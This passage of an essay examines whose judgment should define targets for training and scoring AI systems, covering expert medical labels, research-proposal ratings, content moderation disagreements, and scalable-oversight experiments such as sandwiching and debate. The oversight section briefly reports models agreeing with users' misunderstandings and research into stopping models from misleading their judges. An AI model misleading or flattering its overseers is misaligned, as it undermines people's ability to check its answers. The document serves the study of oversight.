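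*ClinConsensus* (2026) gives some idea of where physicians disagree. It compares 82,500 rubric decisions by 90 physicians, mostly residents, with those of a more senior group of 45. Agreement was substantial overall. The worst disagreements often concerned answers that were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when the patient should go to an emergency department. Physicians may disagree about these answers because a patient might not fill in what a colleague would supply without noticing.

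### What experts prefer, what they agree on and what is true

An expert label may record a preference, a consensus or a correct answer. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) collected preferences. Ten headache specialists, with an average of almost 22 years' medical experience, each wrote a 200–300-word answer to a clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache. Three language models answered the same questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Each specialist then judged the four answers to each of five questions that other specialists had answered, without being told who had written which.

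The specialists put the human answer first in 26 of the 50 evaluations, about twice as often as random choice among four answers would, so they did favour their colleagues' work. But in almost half the evaluations, a specialist preferred one of the AI answers, which the researchers had generated in early 2025.

The specialists preferred the human answers mainly for reasons other than correctness. On a ten-point scale for correctness, the human answers averaged 9.14 and those of Sonnet, an Anthropic model, averaged 9.12. In their comments, the specialists mentioned the flow of the text, unreferenced judgments from clinical experience, and citations of the most important people in the field. Some of these are good reasons, since a landmark trial is better evidence than an obscure one. Others look more like professional taste. The specialists correctly identified the human answer 64% of the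 time, so some may have favoured what they took to be a colleague's writing. A model trained on their rankings could learn to cite famous names as easily as to give better advice.

HealthBench Consensus comes closer to what experts agree on, because it uses only criteria that several physicians endorsed. All three OpenAI models in the table above score between 95 and 96 on it, so it no longer distinguishes them. Their scores differ on the versions that include criteria written for individual conversations. Some of those criteria surely capture important details that a general list would miss, and others may reflect one doctor's preference.

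Experts can also agree on a wrong answer or an incomplete list. Grolleau and colleagues' key facts came from summaries that the patients' own doctors had written. If a doctor overlooked a diagnosis, it was unlikely to become a key fact, and all seven panel members could approve an AI summary that left it out. Working conditions also affect the quality of experts' answers. *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compares physicians' routine answers to online patients with answers from physicians who had ample time and free access to reference works. The unhurried physicians gave considerably better answers, so a developer who uses routine expert answers as the target is setting a lower standard than physicians can meet.

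### When the model is better than the expert

Expert labels become a more serious problem once a model outperforms the people who supply them. Suppose experts are right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a developer scores models by agreement with the experts. A model that is always right scores 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the experts', agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong:

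0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

So it scores 86%. A third model that copies the experts, including their mistakes, scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time. Training towards these labels would push the better models to become less accurate.

This is already a real possibility in medicine. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored physicians' own answers on HealthBench in 2025. But that result also shows why the objection applies less to rubrics than to reference answers written by experts. Physicians set the criteria, and the models met more of them than physicians did. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, especially when writing in a hurry. A model can therefore surpass the experts who wrote the rubric, until it reaches answers whose merits they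 can't recognise. A correct treatment that no physician thought of would earn no points and might lose some.

Defenders of the expert view can reply that expert verdicts are only evidence of the right answer, so where developers can check the answer directly, they should do that instead of relying on the verdict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives mathematics as a field with such clear checks, and cites a 2026 result in which an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a statement mathematicians had proposed as true without a proof. A model trained to match mathematicians' expectations would probably have endorsed the conjecture. But mathematicians can check a disproof line by line, and if every step holds, the conjecture is false regardless of how many of them believed it.

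Scores are also easier to interpret in a field where problems have definite answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so little room for improvement is left. It is harder to tell how much room is left on HealthBench, because nobody knows what a perfect set of answers would score.

Some medical judgments can be checked against a clear outcome, such as a biopsy that confirms or rules out a tumour, but many outcomes are slow to arrive and hard to interpret. Telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance is good advice even if the cause turns out to be indigestion. A developer who scored that advice by the eventual diagnosis would teach the model to take risks with patients' safety.

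### Judging research before anyone has done it

Some judgments have to come before any outcome exists. Baig and colleagues studied one such judgment, choosing between proposals for AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risks from AI systems. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

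Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another, researchers from the other discussion pair shared that preference 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement reached 68% among the judgments that researchers called strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built their test from those judgments, keeping only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77% of the time.

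The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so it seems unlikely that they understood the proposals better than the researchers did, a possibility the copying example above allows.

Part of the gap comes from how the models followed their instructions. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack, and both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well it did so. The models still gave the question too much weight when both proposals in a pair answered the same one. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. With so few pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points either way.

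Recordings of the discussions suggest that about a third of the researchers' disagreements with each other came from misreading a proposal, confusing text or not knowing earlier work, which better information could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about factual questions that can't yet be settled, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A further 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and it isn't obvious that more evidence would resolve those.

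*IdeaTaste* (2026) tries to replace the votes with something closer to an outcome. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely these matched what researchers published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches the researchers pursued. This avoids relying on ten people's opinions. But published papers show what researchers chose to work on, which may not have been the best use of their time, and an excellent proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 would count as a miss.

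## The case for dividing the judgment

The AI safety researchers disagreed about proposals for several reasons, and one score per proposal mixes them. The third view of the target is that developers should separate these reasons. Most judgments have parts, and a person who can assess one part often can't assess another.

For example, patients judge whether a summary of a medical report is clear and answers their questions, because they know best what confuses or worries them. Doctors judge whether it is accurate. Nobody can tell whether the summary worked just by reading it, so developers have to test that by asking patients what they now believe about their condition or looking at how the patients then acted.

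Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this arrangement in *PERCS*. They had GPT-4 summarise 500 medical research abstracts for four kinds of reader: laypeople, students starting out in health subjects, researchers from other fields, and medical experts. Two physicians corrected all 2,000 summaries using a list of eleven kinds of error, from wrong dosages to overstated conclusions. Two readers of each kind then rated 50 of the summaries written for them, on a scale of 1 to 5, for coverage, plainness, factual accuracy and usefulness.

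The experts gave their summaries 1.6 for plainness but 4.6 for usefulness. Averaging the two scores would have lowered the summaries' rating for technical language that suited their readers.

The division was incomplete, because the readers rated accuracy as well. Lay readers gave all 50 of their summaries full marks for accuracy, while the experts gave theirs an average of 4.7. These were different summaries, and the lay readers' may have been more accurate. Still, a rating that never varies can't help a developer find the summaries with mistakes. The usefulness ratings were also opinions, and nobody tested what the readers had understood.

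Coverage is the hardest part to assign. A patient knows whether a summary answers their question about driving, but may not know that it should mention a change of blood thinner. Coverage therefore needs two scores, one for what readers want to know and one for what experts think readers need to know. Whoever divides a judgment into parts strongly influences the result, and any part they forget to list gets no score.

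### What an average hides

Suppose a patient goes home after treatment for a blood clot on the lung. The hospital's letter prescribes 10 mg of apixaban twice a day for a week, then 5 mg twice a day. One AI system writes a friendly, clear summary of the letter that says to take 10 mg twice a day but omits the reduction. Another writes a correct but stiff summary. Patients and doctors score both summaries out of 10, and patients who have read one of them take a ten-question quiz.

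| Part | Who or what scores it | Friendly summary | Stiff summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear? | Patients | 10 | 7 |
| Does it answer patients' questions? | Patients | 9 | 6 |
| Is it accurate? | Doctors | 4 | 9 |
| Did patients understand their treatment? | Quiz | 7 | 7 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 7.25 |

The friendly summary wins on average score because high marks from patients offset its error, but a patient who followed it would keep taking double the correct dose. If the developer instead requires an accuracy score of at least 8, the friendly summary fails no matter how much patients like it.

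Giving accuracy more weight only raises the price of an error. If accuracy counts for a share w of the total and the other three parts split the rest equally, the friendly summary's lead is

2(1 − w) − 5w = 2 − 7w

The stiff summary therefore scores higher overall once accuracy counts for more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the total. But even if accuracy counts for 50%, a summary could make up for two lost points of accuracy by scoring slightly more than two points higher on everything else.

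The developer also has to mark the quiz against the hospital's letter. If they marked it against the summary, and the summary gave the wrong dose, patients who had learned that dose would get full marks.

A summary can meet a minimum standard for accuracy and still contain a serious error if the accuracy score is an average. For example, a summary with nineteen correct statements and one dangerous one is 95% accurate. Requiring that doctors find no serious error would be safer, though doctors will sometimes disagree about what is serious. A minimum also does not reward further improvement once a model has passed it, so the developer may want to keep accuracy in the overall average as well.

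Some trade-offs are harmless. A patient might well accept a rounded number in exchange for a shorter summary, though hardly anyone would accept the wrong dose for a friendlier tone. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise treating human preferences as what AI systems should satisfy, but they accept a single score for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh one value against another, such as quality against cost when buying groceries.

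### Offence and value in American law

American law has divided a judgment in much this way since the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) concerned a man who had posted unsolicited advertisements for sexually explicit books. Five of his brochures reached a restaurant, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. The Court ruled that a state may treat material as obscene only if it meets three conditions:

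- The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex.
- The work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Juries may use their own community's standards to judge whether a work is prurient or offensive. The Court thought the country too large and varied for a single standard, and did not think people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people in Las Vegas tolerate. But it held that the Constitution protects a work of serious value whether or not most people approve of its ideas.

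The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) made the division explicit. Attendants at two adult bookshops in Illinois were tried for obscenity after selling magazines to police. The trial judges told the juries to decide whether the magazines were obscene, including whether they had any value, by considering how ordinary adults in the state would see them. The Court ruled that this was the wrong test for value, because a work's value does not change from place to place with its popularity. Jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. The Court left the state court to decide whether the mistake had affected the verdicts.

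The prosecution has to prove all three conditions, and strong proof of one can't make up for a failure to prove another. A novel with serious value is therefore safe even if it disgusts nearly everyone in town.

The rulings are a weaker precedent for relying on experts. The Court asked ordinary jurors to judge a work's value by imagining what a reasonable person would find in it. Justice Stevens objected in his dissent that reasonable people disagree about value, and that a juror might simply assume the majority is more reasonable than the minority, in which case community opinion would still decide the question. He would have protected any work in which some reasonable people could find serious value. Justice Scalia accepted the majority's test as the best reading of *Miller*, but doubted that anyone can assess artistic value objectively when accomplished people have found art in a copy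 of a soup can.

### What informed users would say

A developer who aims for informed agreement also has to imagine a better-informed user as the judge. If a forum post contains a coded slur, the developer wants the AI to reach the verdict that the forum's members would reach once somebody explained the slur to them. This approach leaves the decision with the users but sets aside verdicts that depend on ignorance.

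Philosophers have used the same idea to define what is good for a person. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes theories on which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives she might lead. Her fully informed self acts as her "Ideal Advisor". Rosati criticises these theories, partly by arguing that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. A being who had grasped every possible life might care about very different things.

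A more modest version avoids much of this problem. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) distinguishes ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities, from informed preferences, which people can form with accurate information and careful thought. Informed agreement requires only the second kind. The reader of "lung cancer spots" needs to know that bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs is still bowel cancer, but doesn't need an oncologist's training.

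The main objection is that nobody can observe what informed users would say, so whoever estimates it may substitute their own view. A company that likes its moderation rules can always claim that the users who object would accept the rules if they understood them. In a similar debate in economics, Robert Sugden, whom Fumagalli quotes, calls the hope of reconstructing people's informed preferences "a mirage", partly because the same choices often support conflicting reconstructions. Fumagalli replies that researchers can usually narrow the possibilities, for example by relying on choices that people make consistently and by using factual questions to check whether people understood their options. But he concedes that the reconstruction also depends on value judgments.

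One of the approaches he defends, from the economist Douglas Bernheim, would limit a developer's freedom to overrule users. Bernheim treats a choice as a mistake only if the available information shows that the person misunderstood the options, and they would have chosen differently had they understood them. Suppose a patient prefers the "lung cancer spots" summary to a correct one because they think it accurately names their disease. If they would switch after an explanation, the developer can discount their first choice. But the developer has to accept the choice of a patient who prefers a short summary and understands what it leaves out.

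Developers can also reduce the guesswork by briefing a sample of users and then asking what they think. This produces real judgments, but only from those users after that particular briefing. Whoever writes the briefing could steer the result, so it would help to have people on both sides of the question check it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because people's preferences also change for reasons other than learning. A forum member who reads insults every day for a year may stop minding them without learning anything, so it is unclear whether an AI should match their earlier or later reaction.

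Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead match each system to standards that suit its role and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They argue that preference training already works somewhat like this. When developers ask labellers which answer is more truthful or follows the instructions better, the labellers give evidence about whether an answer meets a standard, rather than reporting what they personally like. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which takes up this argument, adds that the evidence dates from when the developers collected it, while users and the world keep changing.

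On this account, we don't have to choose between matching patients' judgments of a summary and matching doctors'. A good medical assistant has to be both clear and accurate, and patients' judgments are evidence of clarity, while doctors' are evidence of accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to how developers should combine labels within one part. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of antisemitic trope, a majority vote will miss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected by the harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. They also consider giving some people a veto. Most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, for example, but copyright holders could reasonably object. A veto works like the minimum for accuracy, since other people's enthusiasm can't outweigh it. But someone has to decide who gets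 a veto, and recommending negotiation doesn't help a developer much if the negotiation fails.

### Helping lay people to judge

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can test whether help brings lay people closer to it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a method for this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than lay people but less capable than experts. The lay people try to get good answers from the model, using whatever tools the researchers want to test but no help from the experts. The experts then check how good the answers are.

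Cotra wanted to practise for a time when models know more than any human expert. If lay people could reliably supervise a model that knows more medicine than they do, experts might use similar methods to supervise one that knows more than they do.

A reader of Cotra's post replied that businesses have faced this problem for centuries. A business owner knows what they want from a contract and their lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. The reader thought that an owner who also knew contract law would still usually end up with a much better contract.

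In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of the experiment. One group of participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it all. Participants could chat with an AI model that often made mistakes, and later answered a separate set of questions without it.

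| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, using the best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, after combining their answers | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Earlier estimates for experts or unhurried readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who used the model closed about 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on the exam questions, and about 63% on the reading task. They also did better than the model alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers. Some asked it for separate facts before asking the whole question, or restarted the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent. In the reading task, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

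The experiment was easier than real supervision. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done very well without help.

Help also made participants too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, which was higher than their accuracy. Even when their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. They sometimes believed false claims that sounded plausible, and the model's replies sometimes agreed with their misunderstandings. If a developer had asked these participants whether the help had worked, they would have overrated it.

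Researchers have since tried to make it harder for a model to mislead the person judging it. One method is debate, in which two sides argue for competing answers and the judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares people's answers before and after. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

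The debate group started about ten percentage points below the other group, so it had more room to improve. Its judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of supervision methods across four games. Debate succeeded more often than the other methods at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

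Assistance seems most promising where people can check an answer faster than they could find it, as *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) advises. The paper tested an AI assistant for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. Reviewers with the assistant found at least as large a share of the relevant items as unaided reviewers on six of seven legal requirements, and the items they flagged were at least as likely to be correct on all seven. They were also more accurate than the assistant alone, perhaps because people and the assistant made different mistakes. Unlike a patient who has only the summary, a reviewer can check the assistant's answer against the case file.

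Sandwiching counts agreement with experts as success, so it suits only the parts of a judgment where experts are the authority. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and let an AI write it. These users can't reliably check whether the program works, while an expert can. But if the expert thinks the program should do something else, the user may still be right, because it is the user's program.

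## Content moderation: does public judgment settle the matter?

People make the final decision about what their own software should do. Nobody owns a public conversation in the same way, but moderation is still the best case for matching AI judgments to those of users, because whether a remark is offensive seems to depend on how people take it. But moderators have to decide about much more than offence.

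*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Google researchers, includes a conversation in which a user wishes a chatbot a happy Fourth of July and talks about setting off fireworks. The chatbot tells them to have a blast. Trust-and-safety experts, who typically write the guidelines for safety ratings, labelled the exchange unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. A survey could show that hardly anyone finds the exchange offensive, but not whether the fireworks are legal, which varies by state, or whether the developer forbids its chatbot to discuss them.

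Whether a post is offensive or breaks community norms depends on people's reactions, but whether it is illegal, uses coded language or shows a risk of self-harm does not. Someone who posts a goodbye and offers their belongings to friends may be in danger even if most readers assume they are moving house. Public judgment also doesn't settle whether a post breaks a platform's own rules, which can forbid posts that most users would tolerate.

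### Properties that depend on people

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if things have it because of how people respond to them. The idea goes back to a dialogue by Plato, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives a general form of the link, from the philosopher Crispin Wright:

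x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

In good conditions, people judge a surface to be square when it is square and red when it is red, so the formula seems to fit both, but for different reasons. People judge the surface to be square because it is square, whereas on this view it is red because of how it looks to people. If offensiveness works like redness, a suitable user's judgment makes a comment offensive rather than just providing evidence that it is.

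The conditions of judgment matter, though. A colour-blind person looking at a car at night is a poor judge of its colour. There is no agreed list of good conditions for judging offence, but a reader should presumably see the rest of the thread and know what the words mean in that community. So even a purely response-dependent standard requires informed agreement, which a quick poll about an isolated comment doesn't establish.

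Some properties depend on how people actually respond, not just on how they would respond. In *Acceptance-dependence*, Hindriks (2006) points out that something can be red even if nobody has ever seen it, but it is popular only if many people in some group like it. By the same reasoning, a comment that nobody has read can be offensive, but a forum has a norm against swearing only if its members accept one. Researchers therefore can't discover that norm by polling the general public. American obscenity law accounts for this by letting juries apply their own community's standards.

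Hindriks also discusses properties that depend on an official's ruling. In some games, a goal counts if and only if the referee calls it. In American constitutional law, by contrast, the text of the constitution settles the clear cases, and Supreme Court rulings settle those the text leaves open. Platform rules seem to work like constitutional law. A moderator can settle a borderline case by ruling on it, but a moderator who leaves up content that plainly breaks the rules has made a mistake, even if every user is pleased.

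Offensiveness may also not be like redness at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes theories on which being lovable means meriting love, whether or not anyone does or could love you. Similarly, a comment might be offensive if it merits offence. That would explain why people argue about offence, since someone who says "you shouldn't be offended by that" can accept that most people are offended. On this account, a majority can be wrong, either because it has stopped minding a slur or because it is furious at polite criticism.

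### Whose reaction counts?

Someone who thinks offence is purely a matter of people's reactions still has to decide whose reactions count. In another conversation that Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Of the Black raters, 71% called this unsafe, as did 70% of Latino, 59% of Asian and 44% of White raters. Suppose 44% of White people and 70% of everyone else object to a comment. The objectors would then be a majority only on panels that are less than about 77% White. Jury learning lets whoever picks the jury decide whose reactions count.

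Each of these groups had only about 20 to 25 people, and across all the conversations they differed little in how well they matched the experts. A panel's makeup may therefore matter a lot for particular posts but not much on average.

The poster, the target and the ordinary reader each know different things. The poster knows what they meant, which matters if a rule forbids deliberate provocation, but they want the comment to stay up. The target suffers most of the harm and may catch an allusion that others miss. But politicians are the targets of most political criticism, and few people want them to decide which of it stays up. Ordinary readers are less likely to have a personal interest in the result, but they may know little about how the comment will affect its target.

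A survey of people who use AOL's comment sections suggests that ordinary users' judgments can differ widely from those of professional moderators. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares the judgments of 863 registered users with decisions that professional moderators had already made on ten real comments. Two comments came from each of five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Users chose to leave a comment up 66% of the time, while the professionals had approved half of the comments. Individual users' agreement with the professionals was barely better than chance (kappa 0.086).

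Majority voting would not have helped. Going by the results for each comment, a majority vote would have left up all five comments that the professionals blocked and removed one of the five that the professionals approved. One of the blocked comments doxxed someone, and 78% of users would have left it up. The person it exposed might have answered differently, but the survey didn't include them.

In 35% of decisions to leave a comment up, users said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal, and in another 8% they appealed to free speech. A model that learned from these users which comments are toxic, and then removed them all, would remove many that the same users wanted to keep. In the survey about two filters for a question-answering assistant, the question researchers asked also differed from the decision they had to make.

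Ten comments are far too few to estimate how often users and professionals disagree. Users also saw each comment without its thread or the article it was about. Only one professional decided each case, so some of the disagreement may come from one person's odd decision.

### What specialists add

Wang, Díaz and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The 104 raters, all in the United States, came in roughly equal numbers from different age and racial groups. Each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias, misinformation and company policy. The experts gave each conversation one label and a reason for it.

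| | Experts say safe | Experts say unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters says safe | 46% | 30% |
| Majority of raters says unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The raters' majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. It flagged only two-fifths of those the experts considered unsafe, but when it did object, the experts usually agreed. Because the experts judged half the conversations unsafe, chance agreement is 50% and kappa for this table is (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32. Individual raters scored only 0.20 on a similar statistic. Voting appears to have removed some noise, but the experts still objected about twice as often as the majority.

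In 30% of the conversations, the experts may have recognised a harm that most people overlook, or they may just have had a stricter standard than the raters. In one of these conversations, a user asked why Asian people are so scrawny, and the chatbot said it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts labelled this as biased, but 70 of the 104 raters considered it safe. The possible harm here is that the reply leaves a racial stereotype unchallenged. We can't tell from the dataset which explanation is right, because it contains nothing about the experts' backgrounds and only one expert label per conversation.

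The disagreement over company policy is easier to explain. Agreement between raters and experts was 0.40 for political content and 0.31 for harmful content, but only 0.13 for breaches of policy. Both groups cited policy about equally often, but mostly for different conversations. Such policies can depend on internal information that outside raters never receive, as Wang, Díaz and colleagues note, so adding more raters wouldn't help.

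A specialist may have no professional qualification. Wang, Díaz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which community members spotted gang-related items in Twitter images that specially trained social work students had missed. The best expert on coded language may be someone who grew up hearing it. Questions of legality, however, require knowledge of the law, which people don't gain from experiencing a slur.

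### When moderators overrule each other

Volunteer moderators on Reddit know their own forums well, but they still reverse one another's decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 of these forums (subreddits). By its count, about one case in seven was disputed, meaning that two or more moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions.

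The one-in-seven figure (13.5% of actions) includes less disagreement between people than it suggests, because many disputes began when a bot removed a comment over a keyword and a person then restored it. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Alipour and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often bots were involved. By one count, bots took part in 46% of the disputed activity, and by another, 87% of disputes went from a bot's decision to a person's. Depending on which count is right, disputes purely between people make up between about 1% and 7% of all actions in the logs.

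The real rate of disagreement could also be higher. The moderators took their 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments, so most comments received only one decision, and nobody knows how often a second moderator would have disagreed. The subreddits had also volunteered to publish their logs, and most covered politics or other controversial subjects.

Moderators disagreed more about some rules than others. Among cases with a recorded reason, trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed ones and 5% of the undisputed ones. Suicide made up 1.5% of the disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting rules, such as those on title length, which anyone can check. But they often have to guess whether a stranger is joking or in danger. The moderators were volunteers, so the logs don't show how well clinicians would agree about suicide risk, but they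 do suggest that a developer shouldn't treat one moderator's decision as the correct answer.

Language models did poorly on the same cases. Alipour and colleagues gave six models a comment along with the subreddit's description and rules, asked whether moderators should approve or remove it, and scored the answers against the last action in the log. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on cases where one human moderator had overruled another, which is about what random guessing would get. The models are now dated and didn't see the surrounding thread, so a current model with more context might do better. But its score would still only measure how often it agreed with the last moderator.

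Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, been moderating for 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues take this to mean that experienced moderators correct the mistakes of newer ones. That may be so, but newer moderators may also hesitate to reverse a senior colleague who is wrong, and the logs don't show whether the final decision was correct.

### Being right and being in charge

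The philosopher David Estlund argues that being right doesn't entitle a person to the last word either. In *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007), he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he thinks it is a fallacy to infer that they should rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

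Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund has to find another basis for its authority. He argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but many that are merely mistaken do. Even if the pope knows God's will, for example, atheists can reasonably doubt that he does, so his knowledge doesn't justify coercing them. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund conjectures that no claim to rule based on one group's superior political knowledge would pass this test.

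Caplan objected that majorities impose their will on people just as experts do. Estlund conceded this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and said he had never denied that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan then argued in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that knowing best is a much better reason for being in charge than being more numerous.

This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks a majority of users may remove a comment simply because they are a majority. But Estlund defends democracy on other grounds. He argues that fairness alone can't justify it, because tossing a coin would be just as fair as voting and nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has to respect an acquittal even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials use evidence and argument and so tend to reach the right verdict. A procedure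 can therefore bind people who disagree with a particular result if it does better than chance and is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A poll in which users glance at a comment and click a button involves little of the evidence and argument that help give a trial its authority.

*Authority and Expertise* makes a more practical argument against rule by experts. Obeying an expert helps people only if they can work out what the expert requires more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves. In a society with many competing views, citizens often can't do this, or they have reason to follow different experts. A forum's members may face the same difficulty if the platform announces that unnamed specialists have decided what they can post.

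Estlund is writing about states, and his argument applies only partly to platforms. People can leave a forum more easily than a country, and they accept its terms when they join. But he holds that nobody can consent without realising it, and hardly anyone reads the terms. A doxxing victim may not use the platform at all, and so may never have accepted its terms.

A developer can respect his argument and still rely on specialists, because specialists can label posts without deciding which ones to remove. For example, specialists could supply the labels for a model that detects coded slurs, while the forum's members decide whether such posts should be removed, hidden behind a warning or left alone.

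### Which moderators do people accept?

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) also surveyed 93 American Facebook users about whom they would accept as moderators. The survey used nine real posts that might break rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, nearly all chosen because an earlier group had been sharply divided about them. Each participant saw four posts, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Participants rated each decision-maker on five questions, such as whether it was trustworthy, for a total score between 5 and 25.

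The expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury and 1.81 higher than the algorithm, although Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do better than the panel. The panel also scored about one point higher than the contractor, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants with the least trust in juries often worried that jurors would apply their own beliefs. Participants knew very little about the experts, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

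How legitimate participants considered a moderator depended far more on whether they agreed with its decision than on who the moderator was. The predicted legitimacy rating was about 7.4 points higher for participants who most liked a decision than for those who most disliked it, a difference more than four times the panel's lead over the jury.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, removed this effect by telling participants to suppose they disagreed with every decision. They asked 3,000 Americans to rate imaginary bodies that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Some of these bodies were lay juries, which varied in size, in whether jurors had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and in whether jurors could discuss the content.

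| Who decides | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject, with discussion | 4.33 |
| 30 people representative of the country, tested, with discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts in the subject, no discussion | 4.17 |
| 30 people balanced by political party, tested, with discussion | 4.15 |
| Three people representative of the country, untested, no discussion | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform, untested, no discussion | 3.15 |
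| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

The best lay juries did about as well as experts who worked separately, but slightly worse than experts who could confer. When participants had to choose between two decision-making bodies, they picked the best lay juries about as often as the conferring experts. Enlarging a jury from 30 people to 3,000 brought no further gain. Although the averages were similar, Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats rated the expert panels higher.

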